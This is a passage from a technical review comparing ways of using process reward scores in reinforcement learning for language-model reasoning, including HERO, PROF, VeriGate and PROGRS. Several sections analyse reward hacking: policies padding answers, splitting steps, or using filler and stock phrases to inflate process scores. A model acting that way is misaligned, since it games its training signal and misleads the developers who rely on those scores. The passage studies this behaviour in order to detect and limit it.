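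### Grading within the verifier's groups

A gate treats all wrong answers alike. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep the strict order of right above wrong but grade the answers on both sides. Their method, HERO, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, first splits a group according to the verifier. Within each part it rescales the scores of a reward model so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If z is the rescaled score, the reward is

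−α + 2αz for a wrong answer

1 − β + 2βz for a right answer

With α = β = 0.05, the paper's setting for problems with easily checked answers, wrong answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose A and B are right, C and D are wrong, and the reward model scores A above B and C above D. The four advantages are then +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, close to those from an outcome reward alone. The narrow range limits the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, standardising scales the differences back up, and the choice of α or β has practically no effect.

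HERO's reward model scores whole answers, so HERO tests a way of combining signals, not the value of judging individual steps. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks whose answers are easy to check.

| Starting model | Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | hard to verify | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
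| OctoThinker-8B | easy to verify | 38.1% | 37.6% | 40.1% |
| OctoThinker-8B | hard to verify | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.0% |

A plain weighted sum of the same two signals scored between 55.9% and 58.7% in the setting of the first row, depending on the weight, and so was no real improvement on the verifier alone. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion one raised HERO's average only from 62.0% to 62.8%, which makes distillation a less likely explanation for the gain. (HERO also multiplies every reward in a group by a weight that depends on how much the scores vary. Applied to rewards, as the formula has it, this weight would cancel when GRPO standardises them, so the 1.2 points that Tao and colleagues attribute to it are hard to interpret.)

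In HERO's ablation, giving right answers a flat reward and grading only the wrong ones raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4%. The paper concludes that grading wrong answers matters more than grading right ones. This contradicts the rationale for a gate, which rewards good reasoning only when the answer is right, and it conflicts with H²R's small ablation. One difference is that HERO had eight or sixteen traces per problem to compare, while H²R had two.

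### What a gate leaves unsolved

A gate gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. VeriGate uses PRM scores for such groups, and another option is to raise the success rate before applying the gate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, first trained Qwen3-8B on hard problems split into sub-questions, with partial credit for each correct sub-answer as long as all the earlier ones were correct. They then switched to a gated process reward. On one training set, average accuracy was 55.8% with outcome-only GRPO, 65.9% after the sub-question stage and 66.4% after the gated stage. On another, the figures were 53.6%, 62.4% and 64.8%. The gated stage added 0.5 and 2.4 points, some of which could come from longer training.

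A gate doesn't stop a policy from padding its right answers or copying a style that the scorer rates highly. In Tan and colleagues' length experiment, limiting the bonus to right answers avoided the crash to 1.7%, but accuracy still ended 2.5 points below outcome-only training. PAPO's responses grew to about 4,600 tokens. Some of the extra text was useful checking. On problems that both 7B policies solved, 47.7% of PAPO's responses contained an explicit verification step, against 22.7% for outcome-only training. But a rubric that marks down omissions also encourages the policy to spell out more than a reader needs.

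Controlling length requires a separate term in the reward. In the gated stage of *SCOPE-RL*, a judge labels each step of a right answer as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, reduced by penalties for the other kinds and by a factor that shrinks slowly as the number of steps grows. This stage cut the average response from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens on the first training set and from 6,245 to 5,994 on the second. The share of steps that separate judges called useful rose by about 4 points on each. Those judges used the same five labels as the reward, so the increase partly reflects how well the policy learned the rubric.

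A gate also depends on its verifier's accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested several verifiers on 750 answers to problems with awkward answer formats. One rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones, and a stricter one rejected 90%. Sound reasoning behind those rejected answers would get no reward. A language model trained as a verifier accepted 49.5% of right answers and 6.3% of wrong ones. If a policy solves only 10% of its problems, 0.063 × 0.9 = 5.7% of all its answers would be wrong but accepted, and 0.495 × 0.1 = 5.0% would be right and accepted, so more than half of the accepted answers would be wrong. A process judge might give the reasoning behind these wrong answers low ratings, but under H²R's rule even the lowest rating gives a reward of 0.7.

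## Using process scores to choose training samples

With a correctness gate, process scores still count toward the reward, so a policy can raise its reward by inflating them. A process filter uses the scores only to choose training traces. The most detailed tests are of PROF (process consistency filter), which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026.

### How PROF picks its traces

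1. The policy writes eight traces per problem, twice as many as it will train on, and the verifier checks the answers.
2. A PRM scores every step, and the mean becomes the trace's process score.
3. PROF separates right answers from wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep, so that the four survivors are as close to half right as possible.
4. Among the right answers it keeps the highest scores. Among the wrong ones, a version called PROF-POS keeps traces at random, while PROF-BOTH keeps the lowest scores and so drops wrong answers with mostly sound steps.
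5. GRPO trains on the four survivors with the outcome reward alone.

The table follows an invented group with five right answers. The last three columns give advantages.

| Trace | Mean step score | GRPO on all eight | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | +0.77 | +1 | +1 |
| Right | 0.90 | +0.77 | +1 | +1 |
| Right | 0.85 | +0.77 | dropped | dropped |
| Right | 0.60 | +0.77 | dropped | dropped |
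| Right | 0.50 | +0.77 | dropped | dropped |
| Wrong | 0.80 | −1.29 | −1 or dropped | dropped |
| Wrong | 0.40 | −1.29 | −1 or dropped | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | −1.29 | −1 or dropped | −1 |

The filter is strict on easy problems and lenient on hard ones. If six of the eight answers are right, PROF keeps the two with the highest scores. If only two are right, it keeps both whatever their scores, so trace B, with its two cancelling sign errors, would still earn the full reward on a problem that the policy rarely solves. This leniency may be useful early in training. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of various models' correct traces and describes such traces as stepping stones, because in its simulation they were most common early in learning and then faded. But they don't always fade, since *FAPO* also reports the flawed share staying at around 30% while accuracy rose.

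PROF also penalizes extreme lengths by subtracting 10 from the process score of any trace with only one step or with 30 or more. Since a mean step score can't exceed 1, this ranks such traces last among those with correct answers.

### Why an unpaid score is harder to exploit

With a weighted sum, a higher process score always raises the reward, even for a wrong answer. PROF never rewards a wrong answer, and a higher score doesn't increase the reward for a correct answer that would be kept anyway. A low score can exclude a correct answer from training but can't turn it into a negative example.

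Some pressure remains, because the policy still learns from the samples the filter keeps. Suppose a group has four right and four wrong answers, and half of each contain a stock phrase that the PRM overrates but doesn't affect correctness. If GRPO trains on all eight, the phrase appears in two encouraged traces and two discouraged ones, so the effects cancel. PROF-POS keeps the two right answers with the phrase and, on average, one wrong answer with it, for a net push of +1 towards the phrase. PROF-BOTH keeps the same two right answers, but it keeps the two wrong answers without the phrase because they score lower, so the net push rises to +2.

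Ye and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. They kept the number of training traces at four and raised the number sampled from 4 to 16, which makes the selection stricter. Accuracy rose and then fell, though with PROF-POS it declined only after the number sampled passed 12. In another run, they dropped traces with few steps instead of traces with low scores. The policy got no reward for writing more steps, yet the step count climbed and then suddenly dropped, and accuracy ended at 47.6%, below GRPO's 49.9%.

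### Accuracy against GRPO and Blend

The main comparison includes Blend, the weighted sum R = o + 0.8q. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

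With the better version of PROF for each model, the gains over outcome-only GRPO are 3.0, 1.8 and 1.8 points. But the better version differs between models, and a developer would have to choose one before seeing the test scores. On average, PROF-POS gains 1.8 points and PROF-BOTH gains 1.1, though PROF-BOTH does worse than GRPO on Llama. Ye and colleagues suggest that PROF-POS works better when the PRM is less reliable. That would fit the Llama result, since the PRM's training data came from Qwen models.

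The 50.6% reported for PROF-POS on the 7B model is doubtful. PROF-POS has the same scores on four of the five benchmarks as another variant, which doesn't balance right and wrong answers. The average printed for PROF-POS also matches that variant's scores rather than its own. One of the two rows may be a copying error.

Blend scored lower than GRPO on all three models, by 7.9 points on Llama. With Blend, the 7B model's entropy collapsed while its responses grew longer and more repetitive, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to raise its average step score with verbose filler. Their 2025 abstract reports that PROF beats blending by more than 4%, but Blend is a weak baseline because it did worse than using no process reward. Blend may also have been poorly set up. Its recipe and weight come from *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), which used a PRM trained on long reasoning traces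 and reported an average gain of 4.5% from reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues' description of Blend also doesn't include PROF's guard against very long traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering samples by process score instead of adding the score to the reward.

PROF kept a slight lead over GRPO even with the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. The paper says that the weaker PRM hurts Blend, but Blend did badly with both PRMs, and its average hardly changed, from 47.3% to 47.5%.

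In the main table, PROF sampled eight traces per problem and GRPO only four, which is an advantage in itself. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, eight traces include both right and wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 34% for four traces. Two other tests suggest that the extra sampling isn't the main cause of the gain. Choosing among the eight traces at random barely improved on GRPO, and PROF led by almost 2 points in the matched-compute test, where both methods sampled 16 traces. Its lead was especially large on problems that the untrained model never solved. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's ability to tell good traces from bad on hard problems, but PROF filters right answers least on those problems. The policy may instead have carried over what it learned on easier ones.

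In the ablations, most of the benefit came from filtering right answers. PROF-POS and PROF-BOTH did best, and applying the scores only to wrong answers did worse. Ranking right and wrong answers together did worst, because it removed too many wrong ones. Using the mean step score gave 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum and 50.6% for the sum. Differences that small could be due to chance in a single training run.

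### What the audits found

Ye and colleagues had Claude look for flaws in 2,000 solutions from the untrained 7B model. Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26.28% of the correct answers. Dropping the half of the correct answers with the lowest process scores removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning.

Suppose that 263 of 1,000 correct answers are flawed and 737 are sound. The filter drops 500 answers, including 173 of the flawed ones (66%) and 327 of the sound ones (44%). Of the 500 it keeps, 90 are flawed, or 18%, compared with 26% if the answers had been dropped at random. The filter therefore helps, but most of the answers it drops are sound.

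Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of the correct test answers from the model trained with GRPO and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. The audits before and after training may not have covered the same problems, but if the figures are roughly comparable, outcome-only training accounts for most of the improvement, as one would expect from Wen and colleagues' argument.

A two-point difference is hard to establish. The five benchmarks contain about 1,500 problems. With one answer to each, GRPO's policy would get about 850 right and PROF's about 880, and the difference between their flaw rates would have a standard error of 1.2 points. A two-point gap would reach two standard errors only with about 1,300 audited answers per policy. Rounding adds uncertainty, since rates of 7.5% and 6.4% would also be reported as 8% and 6%. However, the comparison may slightly understate PROF's benefit,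 because PROF solved more problems, and the extra ones are probably hard problems where flaws are more common.

The judge in the audit was instructed to count skipped steps and unsupported jumps as flaws, alongside logical and arithmetic errors. PROF's traces have more steps than GRPO's, so part of the two-point gap may reflect fuller writing rather than fewer mistakes. Other judges give very different rates, such as the near-zero rate Wang and colleagues reported for MATH-500.

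Ye and colleagues' second measure uses no judge. On problems that both policies solved, they made Monte Carlo estimates from eight completions per step. PROF's steps scored higher on every benchmark, by margins from 9.2% on MATH-500 to 37.4% on Minerva Math. However, a high estimate doesn't make a step valid, and writing out intermediate results can also raise the estimate by giving the model that completes the trace more information to use.

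### Rejection sampling with step checks

The same idea works without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, a developer generates many traces, keeps those with correct answers and trains a model to imitate them. Some production pipelines now also check the reasoning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, learned from traces that reached the right answer and passed a check by a language-model critic, which rejected incoherent, repetitive or shortcut reasoning.

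Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, measured what such a check adds. They collected about 20,000 runs by strong models on office-style agent tasks, then fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for the highest process scores. Choosing by process score produced better agents at every size. The largest model passed 86 of 229 tasks at least once in three tries, against 67 with random selection. However, passing required a minimum process score from the same grader that had selected the data, which inflated the gain. The separate task score is better evidence, and it rose by 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike random selection, choosing by process score may also have favoured runs by the strongest teacher model.

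Checking the steps of successful runs can also do harm. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a critic to label individual steps in software-repair runs. They masked the steps labeled harmful, so the student model saw them as context but didn't learn to write them.

| Training data | Problems solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
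| The same, plus 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

Masking steps in the successful runs as well lowered the score by 2.8 points, more than the 1.1-point difference that Slinko and colleagues saw between training seeds. The critic's errors are a likely reason. On 444 hand-labelled steps, only 60% of those it flagged as harmful were harmful, and it caught only 28% of the harmful steps. These errors probably matter more in successful runs, where most steps are useful.

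Even a perfectly accurate answer check can discard useful data. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, while training on the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3%. Keeping only correct answers removed many of the long traces on hard problems. The gap is only two AIME problems, though, and the larger set may have done better just because of its size.

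### Filters in other reinforcement-learning schemes

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) filters out padded samples. It forces the starting model to answer after each step, marks everything after the first correct forced answer as padding, and trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise padding. During GRPO, a right answer with too much padding gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0. In a group of eight with two clean right answers, two padded ones and four wrong ones, the advantages are +1.73, 0 and −0.58 respectively. The padded traces have no direct effect, but their zero rewards lower the group average, which strengthens the push towards the clean ones.

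Parekh and Goyal also checked whether the policy had learned to fool the classifier. On programming problems, they labelled new traces by forcing answers again, and the classifier still separated padded traces from clean ones perfectly after training. A GPT-4.1 judge without access to the classifier's scores rated 73% of the filtered policy's traces as faithful, against 49% for ordinary GRPO. Final accuracy on those problems fell from 21.4% to 18.3%, a difference of four problems out of 131. Each condition had one training run.

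*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses process scores earlier, while an agent is still working. The method samples extra continuations from promising partial attempts and stops very poor ones, then trains on all of them with the task reward. The paper reports gains of up to 5 points on SWE-bench. Stopped attempts count as failures, so a low process score can indirectly cause an attempt to lose its reward, which cannot happen in PROF.

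No independent team seems to have replicated PROF. The closest comparison is a baseline in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026). A simple PRM filter with four traces per problem reached 63.0% on MATH-500, below the 69.7% that outcome-only training reached with 16 traces. This is a weak test of PROF because it used a different filter and gave the two methods unequal numbers of traces.

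### The limits of a perfect filter

Even a filter that kept only valid traces would not guarantee that the trained model reasons soundly. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems, using only valid traces. The quantities each problem requires are known, so a program can check every step exactly. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces almost always went together. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations compared with at most 15 in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces had no arithmetic or formatting errors and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, a mistake that a PRM could easily miss.

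Valid training traces may not be necessary for accuracy. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the words in a tenth of the trace sentences, the model solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, against 58.0% with clean traces, though none of its traces passed the check. Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, likewise found that models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Both studies trained models from scratch to imitate fixed traces, which is very different from reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. But they weaken the assumption that PROF's accuracy gain must come from sounder steps. The filter may also favour traces that are more detailed or easier to imitate, and we can't distinguish these explanations by accuracy alone.

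## Using process scores to rank wrong answers

VeriGate trains on process scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. By contrast, a correctness gate takes no account of the reasoning behind wrong answers, and a process filter gets most of its benefit from right ones.

Groups in which every answer is wrong are common. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before GRPO and 39.9% after one epoch. On DAPO-MATH, which is harder, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better on either dataset.

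### How VeriGate scores a failed group

When all the answers are wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end of the trace:

cⱼ = sⱼ + sⱼ₊₁ + … + sₙ

It then standardises these totals across all steps of all traces in the group and gives every token in a step that step's advantage. The sum is meant to credit a step for the good steps it leads to and to smooth out noise in any one score. The table applies the rule to a group made up of traces C and D, using their earlier scores.

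| Step | PRM score | Total from this step on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, line 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | +2.09 |
| C, line 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.12 |
| C, line 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.16 |
| C, line 4 (wrong sign) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.80 |
| D, line 1 (wrong denominator) | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.48 |
| D, line 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.59 |
| D, line 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.70 |
| D, line 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.80 |

An outcome reward would give every line here an advantage of 0. VeriGate gives C's three correct lines a positive advantage and every other line a negative one, which is the desired result.

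But C's first three lines have the same score and very different advantages. The totals shrink towards the end of a trace because fewer steps remain, so the last step almost always falls below the average. If the PRM gave every step 0.5, VeriGate would still encourage the early steps of failed traces and discourage the late ones. That may be sensible, since mistakes tend to come after a good start, but it doesn't require a PRM. A run with constant or shuffled scores would show how much of the gain comes from this pattern, but the published ablations don't include one.

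### The ablations at 1.5 billion parameters

The table gives accuracy after training on MATH. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that corrects a bias in the original. The last column is the plain average over six mathematics tests.

| Training rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Outcome only, Dr. GRPO | 71.8% | 44.4% | 15.7% | 26.6% |
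| Product of PRM scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| The same, only when all answers are wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate, PRM used in every group | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate, each step's own score only | 70.9% | 38.4% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups has by far the largest effect. On GSM8K it raises accuracy from 31.2% to 71.0%, but outcome-only training reaches 71.1%, so the restriction only keeps the PRM from lowering accuracy on that benchmark. VeriGate's step-by-step credit then adds 1.1 points to the average. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, comes within 1.2 points of VeriGate on average and beats it by 2.8 points on MATH-500.

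The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative gains over GRPO on each benchmark. In absolute terms, the smaller model's average score rose by 3.0 points. AMC accounts for 2.1 of those points, or roughly ten more problems solved if the test has 83, as most of the scores imply. The larger model's average score rose by 1.6 points. Its AIME score rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is only one more problem out of 30 but accounts for about 8 percentage points of the 12% headline gain.

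Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller model only on the 2,969 MATH problems that gave it no reward after an epoch of GRPO. VeriGate averaged 24.7% on the six tests, the product of PRM scores 23.4% and outcome-only GRPO 14.9%. Outcome-only training should barely change a policy that almost never succeeds, particularly since the listed settings set the weight of the penalty for straying from the reference model to zero. Yet the model trained this way scored only 49.4% on GSM8K. Without a score for the untrained model, it is unclear how much of the gap arose because PRM scores helped and how much because outcome-only training did harm.

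### Longer wrong answers can still earn more

VeriGate includes a proof that the advantages don't change if the policy finds a way to multiply all the totals in a group by the same positive number, or to add the same amount to all of them. This is correct, because standardising cancels any such change, but padding doesn't change all the totals in the same way. The table compares a wrong trace of six mediocre steps with a wrong trace of two good ones. The last column shows the result of standardising the step scores before adding them, as *DeepSeekMath* does.

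| Step | PRM score | Total from this step on | VeriGate's advantage | Standardise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long trace, step 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | +1.70 | −3.46 |
| Long trace, step 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +1.07 | −2.89 |
| Long trace, step 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.44 | −2.31 |
| Long trace, step 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Long trace, step 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.82 | −1.15 |
| Long trace, step 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.45 | −0.58 |
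| Short trace, step 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.19 | +3.46 |
| Short trace, step 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.95 | +1.73 |

The long trace's opening gets a much larger push than the short one's, although the PRM prefers every step of the short trace. Standardising first reverses the order, because a below-average step then subtracts from the total. (It still favours extra steps that score above average.)

The proof doesn't cover even a phrase that raises every step score by the same amount, because an extra 0.1 per step adds 0.6 to the long trace's first total and 0.2 to the short one's.

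How much VeriGate's policies exploit this is unknown. Among wrong answers from the policy trained on PRM scores alone, those that the PRM rated highly had more words and more steps, but the paper doesn't report this comparison for VeriGate's own traces. The smaller model could write at most 512 tokens during training, which would have limited any padding.

The broader evidence on exploitation is favourable but incomplete. The test with two PRMs described earlier favoured VeriGate over training on PRM scores alone, but it left out the outcome-only policy, so it can't show whether VeriGate improved the reasoning or only damaged it less. VeriGate also produced far fewer wrong answers with high PRM scores than PRM-only training did, and at the strictest cutoffs its share of such answers approached that of outcome-only GRPO. The PRM's accuracy remains a concern because VeriGate relies on the PRM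 only for problems the policy can't solve, which are probably the ones the PRM judges worst. PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on DAPO-MATH, where many right answers scored low.

### Subtracting the average score of the wrong answers

PROGRS, a method from Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, uses process scores in every group. It adds a weighted process bonus to the usual outcome advantage. The bonus is the answer's process score S if the answer is right, and S minus the average S of the group's wrong answers if it is wrong.

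In the paper's example, the policy has to maximise a fraction in four variables. The policy assumes that all four are equal and answers 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Its solution is tidy and gets a process score of 0.736. The wrong answers in its group average 0.643, so its bonus is 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093. PROGRS doesn't divide the bonus by a standard deviation, so a small difference in scores produces only a small bonus.

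Right answers keep their full scores, which limits what the method can do about lucky ones. If every answer in a group is right, the outcome advantages are 0 and every trace gets a positive bonus. Trace B, with a score of 0.5, would be reinforced less than trace A but not penalized.

The process score is an average over windows of three steps, with a penalty for scores that vary within a window. Three steps at 0.7 give 0.7, while steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.47 despite having the same mean, so a window with one apparent error scores lower than a uniformly mediocre one.

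The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH. The outcome-only baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Training rule | Traces per problem | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 35.1% | 35.6% |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 67.8% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
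| PROGRS without the variation penalty | 8 | 71.8% | 33.5% | 32.5% |

In the paper's headline comparison, PROGRS reaches 74.9% with eight traces per problem, and outcome-only training reaches 69.7% with sixteen. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, because PROGRS also needs a 7-billion-parameter PRM to score every trace. Ye and colleagues' formula puts PROGRS at about 69 units of compute and outcome-only training at 64, so the comparison behind the five-point gain is fair. Some of the gain could still come from distillation from the larger PRM. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report ten runs per policy, but they call them evaluation runs in one caption, so they may have trained each policy only once.

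With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS led on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench but trailed one of the outcome-only runs on AMC, scoring 57.0% against 66.0%.

### Why centring helps

Without centring, training with the process bonus gave slightly lower MATH-500 accuracy than outcome-only training with the same number of traces. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues attribute the benefit of centring to noise reduction and argue that it leaves the expected update unchanged. That argument contains a mistake, and correcting it suggests a different explanation for the benefit.

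For any trace y, the gradient ∇ log π(y) is the change in the model's weights that makes the trace more likely. Averaged over everything the policy might write, these gradients cancel, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. Subtracting a constant from every trace's reward therefore has no effect on the expected update. But PROGRS subtracts only from wrong traces, and over those alone the average is

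Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇P(wrong)

This is the direction that makes wrong answers more likely, and it is generally not zero.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of a right answer, and is right 30% of the time. The gradient is +0.7 for a right answer and −0.3 for a wrong one. The average over all answers is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, but wrong answers contribute −0.21 of that sum. If their average process score is 0.643, uncentred scores contribute 0.643 × −0.21 = −0.135, which pushes the policy towards wrong answers. Right answers with an average score of 0.8 contribute +0.168, so the net push towards right answers is only +0.033. Centring the wrong answers' scores removes the negative contribution and leaves about +0.168.

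So centring does change the expected update for the better. In expectation, subtracting 0.643 from every wrong answer's reward has the same effect as adding 0.643 to every right answer's. Part of the method's advantage over the uncentred version may come from this heavier outcome reward, which a developer could get by changing one weight. An uncentred run with a larger outcome weight would test this.

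Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. With four traces per problem, they tried subtracting the average score of the whole group from every trace, which really does leave the expected update almost unchanged. That version scored 63.8% on MATH-500, against 74.1% for PROGRS. (It did slightly better than PROGRS on AMC and the 2024 AIME, although the paper says PROGRS was best on all six tests.)

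### Should a failed trace ever get a positive advantage?

*CoRPO* (2025) argues that a wrong answer should not get a positive advantage just for scoring higher than other wrong answers. If four wrong answers get graded rewards of −1, −1, −1 and −0.6, GRPO gives the last one an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single right answer would get in a group of four. The policy then learns to write more traces like that one, even if it is far from correct. VeriGate and PROGRS both reinforce higher-scoring wrong answers in this way by design.

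The objection is weaker if training encourages only the correct part of a failed trace. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM only to find the first wrong step, assumed to be the first that scores below 0.8. The steps before it earn a reward of 0.5, and the rest of the trace earns nothing. The method then subtracts the group's average. For traces C and D, with lines of equal length, C's three correct lines would get +0.31, and its last line and all of D would get −0.19. PROGRS would encourage C's wrong line as strongly as its correct ones.

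Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. They also found eight AIME problems that the model failed in all 32 attempts but solved at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model got 32 new attempts from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have a 15% chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,024.

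Their first version rewarded the whole correct opening, and the number of steps per answer rose sharply. The policy had learned to split its work into smaller steps, so that more text came before the first step the PRM rejected. They mostly stopped this by not rewarding the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement. VeriGate's totals create a similar incentive, since its steps end at blank lines and every extra step adds a score.

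| Starting model | GRPO | Weighted sum | One reward per wrong answer | Correct openings rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

These are averages over eight mathematics tests. The method in the fourth column gives each wrong answer a single reward based on the share of its steps before the first mistake. It uses much the same information as the method in the last column but does no better than GRPO on average, so it seems to matter which part of an answer gets the credit. The gains over GRPO are modest and come mostly from small competition sets. On MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench together, they average between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

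### Right answers or wrong ones?

The studies disagree about whether process information helps more with right answers or wrong ones. Ye and colleagues found that filtering right answers mattered more, and Tu and colleagues got worse results when wrong answers could earn process reward. In Tan and colleagues' tests, scoring only right answers beat a version that also counted wrong ones, but that version gave every wrong answer the same score and so did not rank them. HERO's ablation favoured grading wrong answers. *HaPRL* and VeriGate make opposite design choices, and neither compares the two.

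He, Mu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and had a language model mark stretches of reasoning in both right and wrong answers. Training gave less credit to stretches of right answers that contained mistakes, and in wrong answers it penalised only the stretches that the final write-up used.

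| Process reward on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8% | 22.5% | – |
| Right answers only | 32.0% | 22.3% | 90 |
| Wrong answers only | 30.0% | 25.0% | 58 |
| Both | 33.1% | 25.6% | 140 |

Right answers look more useful on one test and wrong answers on the other, AIME 2025. He et al. suggest that wrong answers help more on AIME 2025 because the model is weaker there. But each difference is less than one problem out of 30, and the runs differed in length. The experiment also doesn't cover VeriGate's case, in which every answer is wrong, because the penalty for a wrong answer depends on its outcome advantage, which is then 0.

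Some of the disagreement may reflect how hard the training problems were. Ranking wrong answers against each other requires at least two of them, and the same is true of right answers. With eight traces and a 20% success rate, nearly every group has two wrong answers to compare, but only about half have two right ones. At an 80% success rate the proportions are reversed. Ranking wrong answers therefore has more chances to help in a study on hard problems than in one on easy problems.

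A decisive experiment would train the same policy with the same PRM in four ways: with outcome rewards only, with process scores ranking right answers, with process scores ranking wrong answers, and with both. The process advantages should have the same average size in each version that uses them, or the comparison will partly measure differences in that size. Each of these versions also needs a control with shuffled scores. All the runs should be done once on problems the policy solves about 20% of the time and again on problems it solves about 80% of the time. Ranking wrong answers should be tested separately in mixed groups and in all-wrong groups, because at a 20% success rate only 17% of groups of eight are all wrong. The study should also report the trace error rate, since ranking right answers might reduce flawed reasoning even where ranking wrong ones improves accuracy more.

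Singh and colleagues needed dozens of training runs per condition to establish gains of about one point, which gives a sense of the scale required. VeriGate should also be compared with their method, which needs no PRM. Instead of extracting a signal from failed groups, they predicted the policy's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems and trained on eight, mostly those closest to 50%. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another with the same number of generated tokens.

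The selection increased the share of groups with both right and wrong answers in every setting that used the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. It usually helped when the candidate problems were too hard on average, so that it moved training towards easier ones. When the selection instead aimed for a 25% chance of success, the gain disappeared on both models. Evidently, a group that produces an update is not always worth training on, and VeriGate's all-wrong groups come from the hardest problems.

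## What each reward does to legibility

Most of the few experiments that vary the training reward and also test legibility reward some form of readability directly, without a PRM.

### Training against a small verifier

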